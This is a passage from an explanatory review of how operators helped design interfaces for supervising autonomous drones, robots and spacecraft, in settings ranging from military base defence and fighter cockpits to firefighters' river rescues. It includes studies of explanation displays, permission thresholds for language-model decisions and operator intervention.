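The designers had let operators call plays by mouse, touch or voice, partly because earlier research had found that most users like having several methods. People in the first experiment also liked the idea, and the security forces in particular spoke well of voice commands, which resembled the dispatch calls they already made.

However, they mostly used the mouse when they were free to choose. Two people used speech and one used touch, and nobody completed a play by touch. The speech software misrecognised about 22 per cent of words, even in phrases it was supposed to know, and the touchscreen sometimes needed three taps.

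The designers responded by enlarging the touch area of each play icon from about 6 to 8 millimetres across, about half the width that a US military standard recommends. They also expanded the speech system from 2,160 possible phrases to tens of millions. In the second experiment, the operators called 388 plays, using speech for three and touch for none. The error rate for words in known phrases was still about 23 per cent, and people may have needed more practice with the larger vocabulary.

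Two of the operators who used speech didn't confirm their plays straight away. The software had made a plan and was waiting for approval, but they went on to other tasks, and the spoken plays took an average of 14 minutes to complete. They may have thought that speaking the command was enough. Officers testing the Navy's air-defence display had a similar problem when they couldn't tell whether a click had given an order.

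Speech was more successful for questions. Operators could ask which vehicle would reach the flight line fastest, and they chose to use speech to get most of the information for the commander's queries despite the recognition errors. This may be because a spoken question saved them from searching several displays, whereas calling a play took only a couple of clicks. Designers would not have discovered this difference by asking these experts in advance whether they wanted voice control.

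### Seventeen vehicles in Australia

The United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand then developed the idea together. Australian Defence Magazine's *Autonomous Warrior gets underway at Jervis Bay* calls their system Allied Impact, or AIM. Experts from the air forces of three of these countries had already tried a control system developed in the United States, according to iTnews' *Defence is building a system to control autonomous fleets*. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that one operator managed 17 vehicles in the 2018 trials, six of them real and 11 simulated.

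Seven military experts took part, but in the six live trials they only watched, commented and rated the system while an experienced AIM operator controlled it. The live trials therefore show what someone who knows the system well can do with it, but provide little evidence of how an ordinary crew member would manage.

The experts took the controls in seven simulated trials, each lasting an hour and containing 35 tasks. On average, they completed more than 92 per cent of the mission and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder, though it is only an inference that these figures come from the seven trials. Their workload was acceptable, but they dropped some less important tasks. Pongracic and colleagues give no response time for crews using older equipment, so it is hard to say whether 100 seconds is good.

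All seven experts thought AIM could shorten response times, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed. These are informed opinions, but a staffing decision would need evidence from longer shifts in which operators are tired and several things go wrong at once.

Drones are now used in real base defence as well as in simulations. The Washington Examiner's *US military sites deploy drones for security as recruitment fluctuates* (2026) reports that autonomous drones increasingly help guard American military sites, supporting human guards rather than replacing them.

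### The Task Manager's buried details

An operator who is good at calling plays can still lose track of why each vehicle was sent out. The researchers therefore gave IMPACT a Task Manager, which lists the jobs that need doing, and later designed a version for operators who share the work with a teammate.

In that version, the main window showed each task as an icon, with the most urgent in the top row. The circle around each icon was solid if the operator had to do the task, dotted if the teammate did, and made of dots and dashes if both did. Clicking an icon opened a second window with the message that had started the task, the time since then, and a list of subtasks showing which were complete.

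Frost and colleagues tested the interface with 24 people, half of whom worked with a human teammate and half with an autonomous one. On a five-point scale, participants rated it 4.38 for overall look and feel, 4.46 for how well it prioritised tasks and 4.42 for making the next steps clear.

Yet the same people complained that information was hard to find. They had to open a task's window to check its progress and inspect the circles one by one to see how the work was divided. They also couldn't easily tell which play belonged to which task. The ratings alone would have given the researchers little reason to change anything.

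The redesign kept all the functions and moved the information:

- A bar under each icon now has one section for each subtask, and a section fills in when that subtask is complete. With two of three sections shaded, an operator can see at a glance that one step remains. Clicking a section shows its details without opening the second window.
- Each task has its own colour, and any play the operator calls in response has the same colour on every display.
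- Columns replace the circles. The operator normally sees "mine" and "shared" columns and can open more columns for each teammate's tasks.

These are sensible responses to the comments, but two of them have drawbacks. Plays used to have individual colours. Now, two plays called for the same task will share a colour, which links them to the task but makes them harder to tell apart. Participants disagreed about whether to display a teammate's tasks, though all wanted to be able to look them up. Hiding those tasks by default simplifies the window, but an operator might then not notice that a colleague is overloaded.

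Frost and colleagues had not tested the new version. They proposed comparing it with the old one, and expected people to perform better with it and prefer it. They don't say whether any of the 24 participants had military experience. Most of the participants' requests were general advice about putting frequently needed information where users can see it, so a usability specialist might well have suggested the same things.

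### The Navy's returning and new operators

The US Navy wanted one style of interface for different kinds of vehicle. *Development of Control Station Human-Machine Interface (CaSHMI) for Unmanned Systems*, by Morrison, Ewart and colleagues, describes a design for controlling aerial and undersea drones from submarines, surface ships and ground stations. A common design should reduce training, since sailors would not have to learn a new interface when they move from one drone to another. Maia Cook, who had interviewed drone crews with Smallman, led the human factors work.

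The team started with a scenario and listed the tasks common to the different vehicles and control stations. It then held two rounds of workshops with eight operators and domain experts each, followed by more detailed sessions with 15. These included vehicle operators, sensor operators and mission commanders. Some people came back for later sessions, so fewer than 31 people took part in total.

Morrison and colleagues don't explain the mix, but it offers some protection against two problems that arose in air traffic programmes. A team that keeps the same experts may design for those experts' personal habits, a risk the FAST developers ran with their first five controllers. Regular participants also learn what every symbol means and stop noticing the unclear ones, which someone seeing the screen for the first time will hesitate over.

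If the team invites only new people, each group may want to reopen decisions that an earlier group settled, as happened with the Advanced Automation System. Returning operators can remember why the team rejected an idea and check whether a revision fixed what they had complained about. If three returning submariners liked a new battery display but four newcomers misread it, the team would learn that the display works only after someone explains it.

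This works only if the team keeps the two groups' reactions separate. In a joint discussion, a confident regular could explain the symbol before any newcomer admitted being puzzled. The mix also doesn't help if everyone comes from the same unit and shares its habits.

The team's numbers came partly from a model of human performance, which breaks a task into steps, such as finding a button, deciding to press it and moving the hand, and adds up a standard time for each. By this estimate, the new design was better than the alternatives for changing a vehicle's height or speed and for monitoring its route, and about equal for adjusting how it circles. The method is useful before a prototype exists, but it assumes that the operator knows what to do, so it would not have predicted IMPACT's forgotten confirmations. Demonstrations with real vehicles in 2016 showed that the software could send commands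 and receive data, but not whether operators make fewer mistakes with it.

### Directing drones from a fighter cockpit

The IMPACT operator sits at a desk with four monitors and has no job other than directing the vehicles. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center are designing for a fighter pilot who might direct four or more drones during a combat mission. Planning software would propose what each drone should do, and the pilot would supervise the plan, choose between alternatives or adjust one.

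A plan for an air strike has far too many properties to show on one screen, whereas a navigation app can describe a route by its time, distance and fuel use. For *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) worked with military pilots to organise these properties in an abstraction hierarchy, which maps a system from its purpose at the top to its physical parts at the bottom. Each level shows how the level above is achieved and why the level below matters.

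| Level | What it contains for a drone mission | When the pilot sees it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the whole mission | Always |
| 2 | Compliance with the mission's objectives, and level of risk | Always |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and use of resources; risk to the pilot's aircraft, the drones and other friendly forces, and risk of a mishap | Always |
| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance | On request |
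| 5 | Physical parts, such as the state of the engine and hydraulics | On request |

If one drone's engine loses power (level 5), the drone flies more slowly (level 4) and will reach its target late (level 3). The plan then meets its objectives less well (level 2), and the mission is less likely to succeed (level 1). A mechanic would start with the engine, but a pilot in combat first needs to know that the plan has a timing problem, and can look for the cause if there is time.

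The hierarchy gave the designers a basis for deciding what to keep on the screen. One established approach, ecological interface design, shows every level all the time, and another shows only what has gone wrong. Ernst and colleagues compromised by always showing the top three levels as bars and icons and putting the lower levels one click away. The icons are grey when all is well, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one.

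In their example, a missile launcher appears near an airfield that the drones are about to attack. The icon for risk to the drones turns red, and the software offers two new plans. The pilot sees both beside the current plan, with the same icons in the same places, and can compare routes and timings. One plan might be more likely to destroy the target but lose more drones. The choice then depends on how much the target matters, which is for the pilot to judge.

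The percentages might mislead a pilot, though. One illustration shows 60 per cent compliance with objectives, 80 per cent risk and 40 per cent overall success. Ernst and colleagues say that compliance and risk together produce the figure for overall success, but they give no formula. Subtracting the risk from 100 per cent leaves 20, and the average of 20 and 60 is 40. If the software calculates it in a similar way, "40 per cent" is a score, and a pilot who mistakes it for the probability of success could make a bad choice.

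### What the fighter pilots changed

A companion paper, *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026), reports a first workshop in which German Air Force pilots reviewed a mock-up. The pilots liked the layout, and the bars and icons made sense to them, but they thought the display had too much detail about risk. They also wanted more information on the map and the drones' tasks shown on a map instead of in a text schedule.

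Pilots had helped to build the hierarchy, so their complaint about risk suggests that it could correctly include several kinds of risk without pilots wanting to see each one separately in flight. The Navy's air-defence designers had a similar experience with their unpopular coloured squares. However, the pilots were judging a mock-up in a workshop. In a simulator, with a missile approaching, they might want to know immediately whether it threatened them or a drone.

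The pilots also preferred the drones to fly as autonomously as possible, and wanted a quick way to set limits, such as a new no-fly zone or "Always keep 50% of UAV within X miles to ownship". When changing a plan, they wanted to work near the top of the hierarchy, for example by accepting more risk or prioritizing tasks over timing, and let the software work out the rest.

Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues don't say how many pilots attended. They plan to revise the design and then test it in a flight simulator. Earlier studies found that airline and drone pilots could accurately spot abnormal conditions on displays built the same way, but recognising a fault is easier than choosing between two plans for an attack.

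The US Air Force intends to fly its own drones, known as Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside crewed fighters. First-hand public accounts of operators shaping the drones' controls are hard to find. *Interface Design for Collaboration With Semi-Autonomous Agents From an Airborne Aircraft* (Steveneson, McGuirl and Miller, 2023) covers a related American case, weapons that can react to new threats and attack unplanned targets after launch. The researchers interviewed graduates of the Air Force Weapons School, used diagrams to work out what information the crew would need at each point, and sketched possible screens. Graduates of this advanced course are an excellent source on tactics but, like the F-16 test pilots, a less reliable guide to what an average crew would find clear.

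### Limits for a satellite's software

Satellite operators face a similar question of how to direct software without steering the spacecraft themselves. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed through repeated discussions with engineers and members of the Space Force. In the imagined mission, an operator uses several spacecraft to inspect another. A neural network chooses each movement, and a separate safety filter changes any command that would break a limit, much as the F-16's system takes over only to avoid hitting the ground.

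The operator can choose whether to save time or fuel, compare several proposed paths and select one. On another screen, the operator sets the safety limits and drags them into order of priority, which matters when limits conflict. For example, turning the solar panels towards the Sun might charge the battery but expose a sensitive camera, and somebody who knows the mission has to decide which to protect first. A timeline is meant to show when the filter intervened and why.

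The German pilots would probably recognise this way of working, since they too wanted to set priorities and limits. However, the satellite operator can't adjust the balance between mission goals during the mission. The team had hoped to offer this, but the method was not mature enough, so the operator has to choose among networks trained with different priorities. The safety limits are much easier to change. This difference reflects what the algorithms could do, regardless of what the operators might have preferred. Hobbs and colleagues present the screens as mock-ups and leave it to later research to test whether they help anyone understand or control the spacecraft.

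## Firefighters designing an interface for autonomous rescue drones

The firefighters of South Bend, Indiana, know river rescue well and were already flying drones by hand in 2019, when computer scientists from the University of Notre Dame began designing a more autonomous system with them. *The Next Generation of Human-Drone Partnerships* (Agrawal, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes the project, called DroneResponse, and has two co-authors from the fire department. These firefighters had a working prototype to criticise, unlike the drone crews who had to imagine their future automation.

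### Six sessions about a river rescue

The main task was to find a person in a river. A drone commander starts the search. Several drones then take off and fly search patterns while software examines their camera images. If the software's confidence that it has found a person passes a set threshold, the drone raises an alert. The commander then looks at the video and confirms or rejects the sighting.

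Fifteen emergency responders and ten researchers took part in six sessions, three of which were about the design of the screen.

| Date in 2019 | Emergency responders | Purpose or material |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April | Fire chief, drone coordinator, chief of operations | Agreeing on aims |
| 23 May | The same three | Writing scenarios |
| 27 June | Fire chief, drone coordinator, six firefighters, a fire inspector | Choosing tasks |
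| 12 July | Drone coordinator, one firefighter | Paper prototype |
| 28 August | Fire chief, drone coordinator | Working prototype |
| 2 September | Fire chief, drone coordinator, six drone operators | Working prototype |

Researchers also rode along with shift supervisors in July. In the paper session, the firefighters demonstrated their existing drone software, then moved cut-out maps, video windows and fire engines around until the layout suited them. In the last two sessions, they watched simulated drones and told the researchers what they thought was happening and what they wanted to be able to do. Some scenarios contained deliberate faults, such as a drone flying home for a new battery when it still had over 80 per cent of its charge.

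The fire chief selected the responders for their skill in drone piloting and river rescue, and nearly everyone in the two prototype sessions was a certified drone pilot. An ordinary fire crew would know less about drones. The chief also attended both sessions, which may have made his staff less likely to disagree with him.

### Cards about display errors

To give the firefighters some of a human factors specialist's knowledge, the researchers made cards, each describing a common design error that harms situation awareness. One card showed a "low battery" warning placed so that nobody could tell which of two drones it meant. The firefighters then thought of examples from their own work.

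The paper session, held without the cards, produced one design contribution, while the two sessions with cards produced five and six. This is weak evidence that the cards helped, because those two sessions also had a working prototype, and the last one had eight responders instead of two. Seven of the eight people who answered a questionnaire agreed that the cards had helped them describe their ideas.

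### Three changes to the design

The first screen had a permanent panel on the right with small video pictures, alarms and buttons. An operator could enlarge a video, but the panel stayed visible so that nobody would concentrate on one drone and miss a problem with another. The firefighters wanted to concentrate on one possible sighting at a time, because they clear each before going on to the next. "When we find a victim we don't care about anything else," one said. In the revised version, the video fills the main display, the buttons for responding are on top of it, and each sighting has its own tab showing the probability that it is a victim.

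The researchers accepted that the commander would stop watching the other drones, and added a technical operator to watch them. This protects the search, but the fire department has to find another trained person for every call.

For the second change, the researchers gave victim alarms their own colour. One scenario had set off three alarms at once, for a possible victim, a low battery and lost contact with a responder's tracking device. The firefighters first said they could prioritise the alarms themselves, then asked for bright red to mark victims. However, losing contact with a responder could also mean that someone is in danger, and that alarm still has the same colour as the one for a low battery.

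The third change was for the crew in the rescue boat, who depended on the radio in the early prototype. The firefighters knew how crowded the radio gets and how often messages fail, so they proposed that confirming a sighting should automatically send a map pin to the boat. The researchers drew up a phone app showing the victim's picture and location, the distance, and the estimated time of arrival. A usability specialist reviewing the commander's screen would have had little reason to think of sending this information to the boat.

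The firefighters' behaviour revealed a problem they had not raised. When one drone flew off the map, they recognised a "flyaway" and stopped monitoring it, although the side panel still showed its status. In response, the researchers added more alarms and made the technical operator responsible for flyaways.

### What the drones decided and what the commander saw

In this design, the drones plan their own search routes. A drone that detects a likely victim stops searching and tracks the person without needing human permission, and the firefighters agreed that it should. A drone with a low battery flies home while another replaces it. People decide whether a sighting is real and can ask for pictures from another angle.

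The display is for the incident commander, who runs the whole rescue, or a deputy. Its map shows each drone in its own colour, with its recent path and planned route. The display also gives each drone's altitude, battery level and current task. After the firefighters asked about wind and darkness, the researchers agreed to add reminders of conditions that affect the drones.

The reasons for the drones' actions were harder to show. "Why is it flying there?" one firefighter asked. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that the screen should show what each drone was currently allowed to do. They also proposed a post-mission review of why the drones had acted as they did, although they had not discussed this directly with the firefighters.

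The researchers evaluated the interface by taking notes on the firefighters' reactions to simulated flights. They did not measure whether it helped the firefighters find a victim faster than their existing drones did. The researchers thought the prototype was not yet safe enough for field tests with firefighters, and that a failure might damage the firefighters' trust. They planned field tests for spring 2020 and set up a review board with the fire department and the city to decide when the system was ready for a live emergency.

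### Explanations that lowered awareness

The next study changed the researchers' minds about how much to explain. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) began with a box that opened whenever a drone changed its behaviour. For example, the box might show that the drone had detected mist, and how much it had reduced its speed and height in response. They showed recorded missions to 26 students from a drone software course, and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

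The revised design shows the event and the drone's response in a short message beside the drone on the map. The full box, which now includes video frames as evidence, opens only when the software's confidence is low.

The researchers then tested recorded missions on 78 online workers, who each watched one, and seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. Two of the recordings combined a real sighting of a person with a false report of mist. Of the workers given short explanations, 64 per cent understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48 per cent of those given detailed ones. Each recording had only about 16 workers on average, so a few people could account for the difference, but it fits the students' results. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommended showing no more than four pieces of information about the drones' decisions.

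In another recording, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person, and five of the seven drone experts believed it was a person. The researchers concluded that explanations had made people more likely to accept the drones' errors, but every recording included some explanation, so the experiment can't show what viewers would have believed without one.

Opening the full box only when confidence is low also has a weakness, because software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. In the recording with short explanations, the drone reported the non-existent mist with high confidence, and only two of the seven experts noticed the mistake. These experts were pilots, developers and researchers, and none was listed as a firefighter. A firefighter might have looked harder at a supposed victim, but the study did not test this.

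### Who can judge a drone's limits

"The autonomous part is so new to us," one of the South Bend firefighters said. Their experience still led them to ask whether the image recognition would work with infrared cameras in poor light, and how it would tell a person clinging to a branch from a rescuer standing on the bank.

They could not answer these questions themselves. An engineer who knows which pictures the software learned from can predict that it will do badly with infrared, but only test flights over water at night would show how many people it misses. The rescuers would then have to judge whether that number is acceptable, because they know how else they could search the river. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026), a position paper based on other projects, also distinguishes incident commanders from technology operators. It calls for explicit authorisation and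 clear rules about when software must refer a decision to a person.

Drone pilots and engineers knew of a different hazard from an earlier accident, in which a pilot had left the throttle of a hand-held controller fully down. This had no effect while software was flying the drone, but when the pilot took control, the drone fell 30 metres and broke. Agrawal and colleagues therefore suggested blocking take-off until the hand controls are in the right position. The firefighters also proposed permanently colouring each controller so that nobody would pick up the wrong one.

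A similar mistake happened in spring 2023. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the group's autonomous drones left its permitted area and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The supervising pilot had set the throttle too high and had not told the drone what to do at the boundary, then lost track of where it was going and reacted too late. The group had known about throttle mistakes for years, but that was evidently not enough to prevent this one.

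Chambers and colleagues thought it short-sighted to blame the pilot and developed a way to search for such weaknesses. Software first tries many wrong or badly timed actions on simulated drones. People then repeat selected tests in the simulator, and some of the tests the system passes are then repeated in real flights. This can reveal dangerous combinations that neither a firefighter nor a pilot would think to mention in a design session.

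### Trials outside the laboratory

By 2022 the drones were flying in a training exercise with firefighters from Michigan City, on the shore of Lake Michigan. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Fighting for Intelligent Solutions that Save Lives*, the drones could detect people in the water, plan their own routes and coordinate tasks with each other. The local radio station 95.3 MNC (2022) reported that they made the process faster and more accurate, but gave no figures. Cleland-Huang and Scheirer's *Interactive Human-Drone Partnerships in Emergency Response Scenarios* (2025) lists a later public demonstration of several drones searching together. Neither event was a real emergency, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often the drones would miss a victim.

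The firefighters' complaint about the radio also led to a tool that labels places in the drones' live video, so that responders can see information they would otherwise hear only briefly over the radio. The tool is described in *Human-Drone Collaborations in Human-on-the-Loop Emergency Response Systems* (Agrawal, 2022).

Li, Katsiuba and colleagues in Zurich thought that earlier research had exposed firefighters too little to real drone operations. For *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024), they flew two drones in two firefighting exercises and interviewed the participants afterwards. The firefighters found the visual signals adequate, but spoken instructions overloaded them with information. Firefighters and commanders both thought that information from the drones could go to the whole team, not only to the commander, much as the South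 Bend firefighters had wanted the pin to go straight to the boat.

### Drones that interpret clues

The Notre Dame group has since let its drones make more decisions. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to judge whether an object such as a hat or a backpack belongs to a missing person and how the drones should respond. Another program estimates how likely each search strategy is to succeed, and these estimates determine when a drone needs permission.

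Suppose that searching the area around the last sighting has a 65 per cent probability and following trails has a 10 per cent probability. A drone can continue the area search alone, but needs a person's approval to switch to the trails. If four strategies are all between 21 and 23 per cent, the drone can switch among them and only has to notify the operator. The drones have more freedom when the system is less certain. This makes sense if the strategies are equally good, but the estimates may be close only because the system lacks information that a rescuer has, such as that the missing child is afraid of water.

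A drone can also make a short detour on its own if the likely benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Fixed limits, such as those on altitude and battery reserve, apply whatever the language model recommends. In a simulated search for a lost girl, the software found a red hat by a lake and proposed searching the water, a change of strategy that a person had to approve.

The researchers took the rescue advice from published literature and set many of the probabilities using their own judgement. They were still working with rescue experts to check the advice and when the system requests help. In 2019, firefighters had influenced the screen while it was still a paper prototype, but here the engineers drafted the rescue rules before experts checked them.

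*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2025) adds an independent check, which compares the language model's plan with a separate map of where the missing person is likely to be. The map accounts for how far the person could have travelled and which features, such as trails, tend to attract lost people. The system approves plans that fit the map well, sends borderline ones to a human and rejects poor ones.

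The researchers ran about 350 simulated tests based on ten missions. When the clue was in a plausible place, the check approved 53 per cent of the plans, sent 43 per cent to a person and rejected 5 per cent. When the clue was far from the last sighting, the check approved 26 per cent and rejected 44 per cent. Approvals rose after they updated the map to include the clue.

That update makes the check less independent, because the language model determines whether a clue is relevant enough to change the map. If it wrongly links a stranger's hat to the missing person, the same error could produce a bad plan and make that plan look reasonable. The model correctly dismissed all the irrelevant clues in the tests, but there were only ten. The approval rates also don't show how many of the approved plans an experienced search leader would have chosen.

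### When experienced operators step in

Even a good rule for asking permission leaves the operator to notice other problems and decide when to intervene. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 27 people supervising a simulated ground robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to head for. The researchers then continued the simulation to see how much more of the tunnel the robot explored.

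The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with intermediate experience and the five experienced operators. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot stopping near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover. Robots explored significantly more after help from the two more experienced groups than they did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better without help.

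Novices were also about as confident as the experienced operators, rating themselves 7.0 out of 10 on average, against 6.8. The intermediate group averaged 4.2. However, eight people's ratings were missing, and five experienced operators are too few to represent experts in general. The main analysis also appears to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person contributed four, so the differences are less certain than they appear in the published statistics.

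"Experience" here meant experience with robots and AI, not with rescue, so a veteran firefighter could count as a novice and might interrupt a drone that was about to solve its own problem. The South Bend pilots were probably somewhere in between, since they knew how drones fly but not how these ones made decisions. Waiting can also do more harm in a river than in a simulated tunnel, so a firefighter may have good reason to step in early when a person is in the water.

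Most participants, especially the novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. That would suit a firefighter with little experience of autonomy, as long as the software can detect that it has a problem. It would not have helped with the drone that mistook an object for a person, because the software did not detect the error.
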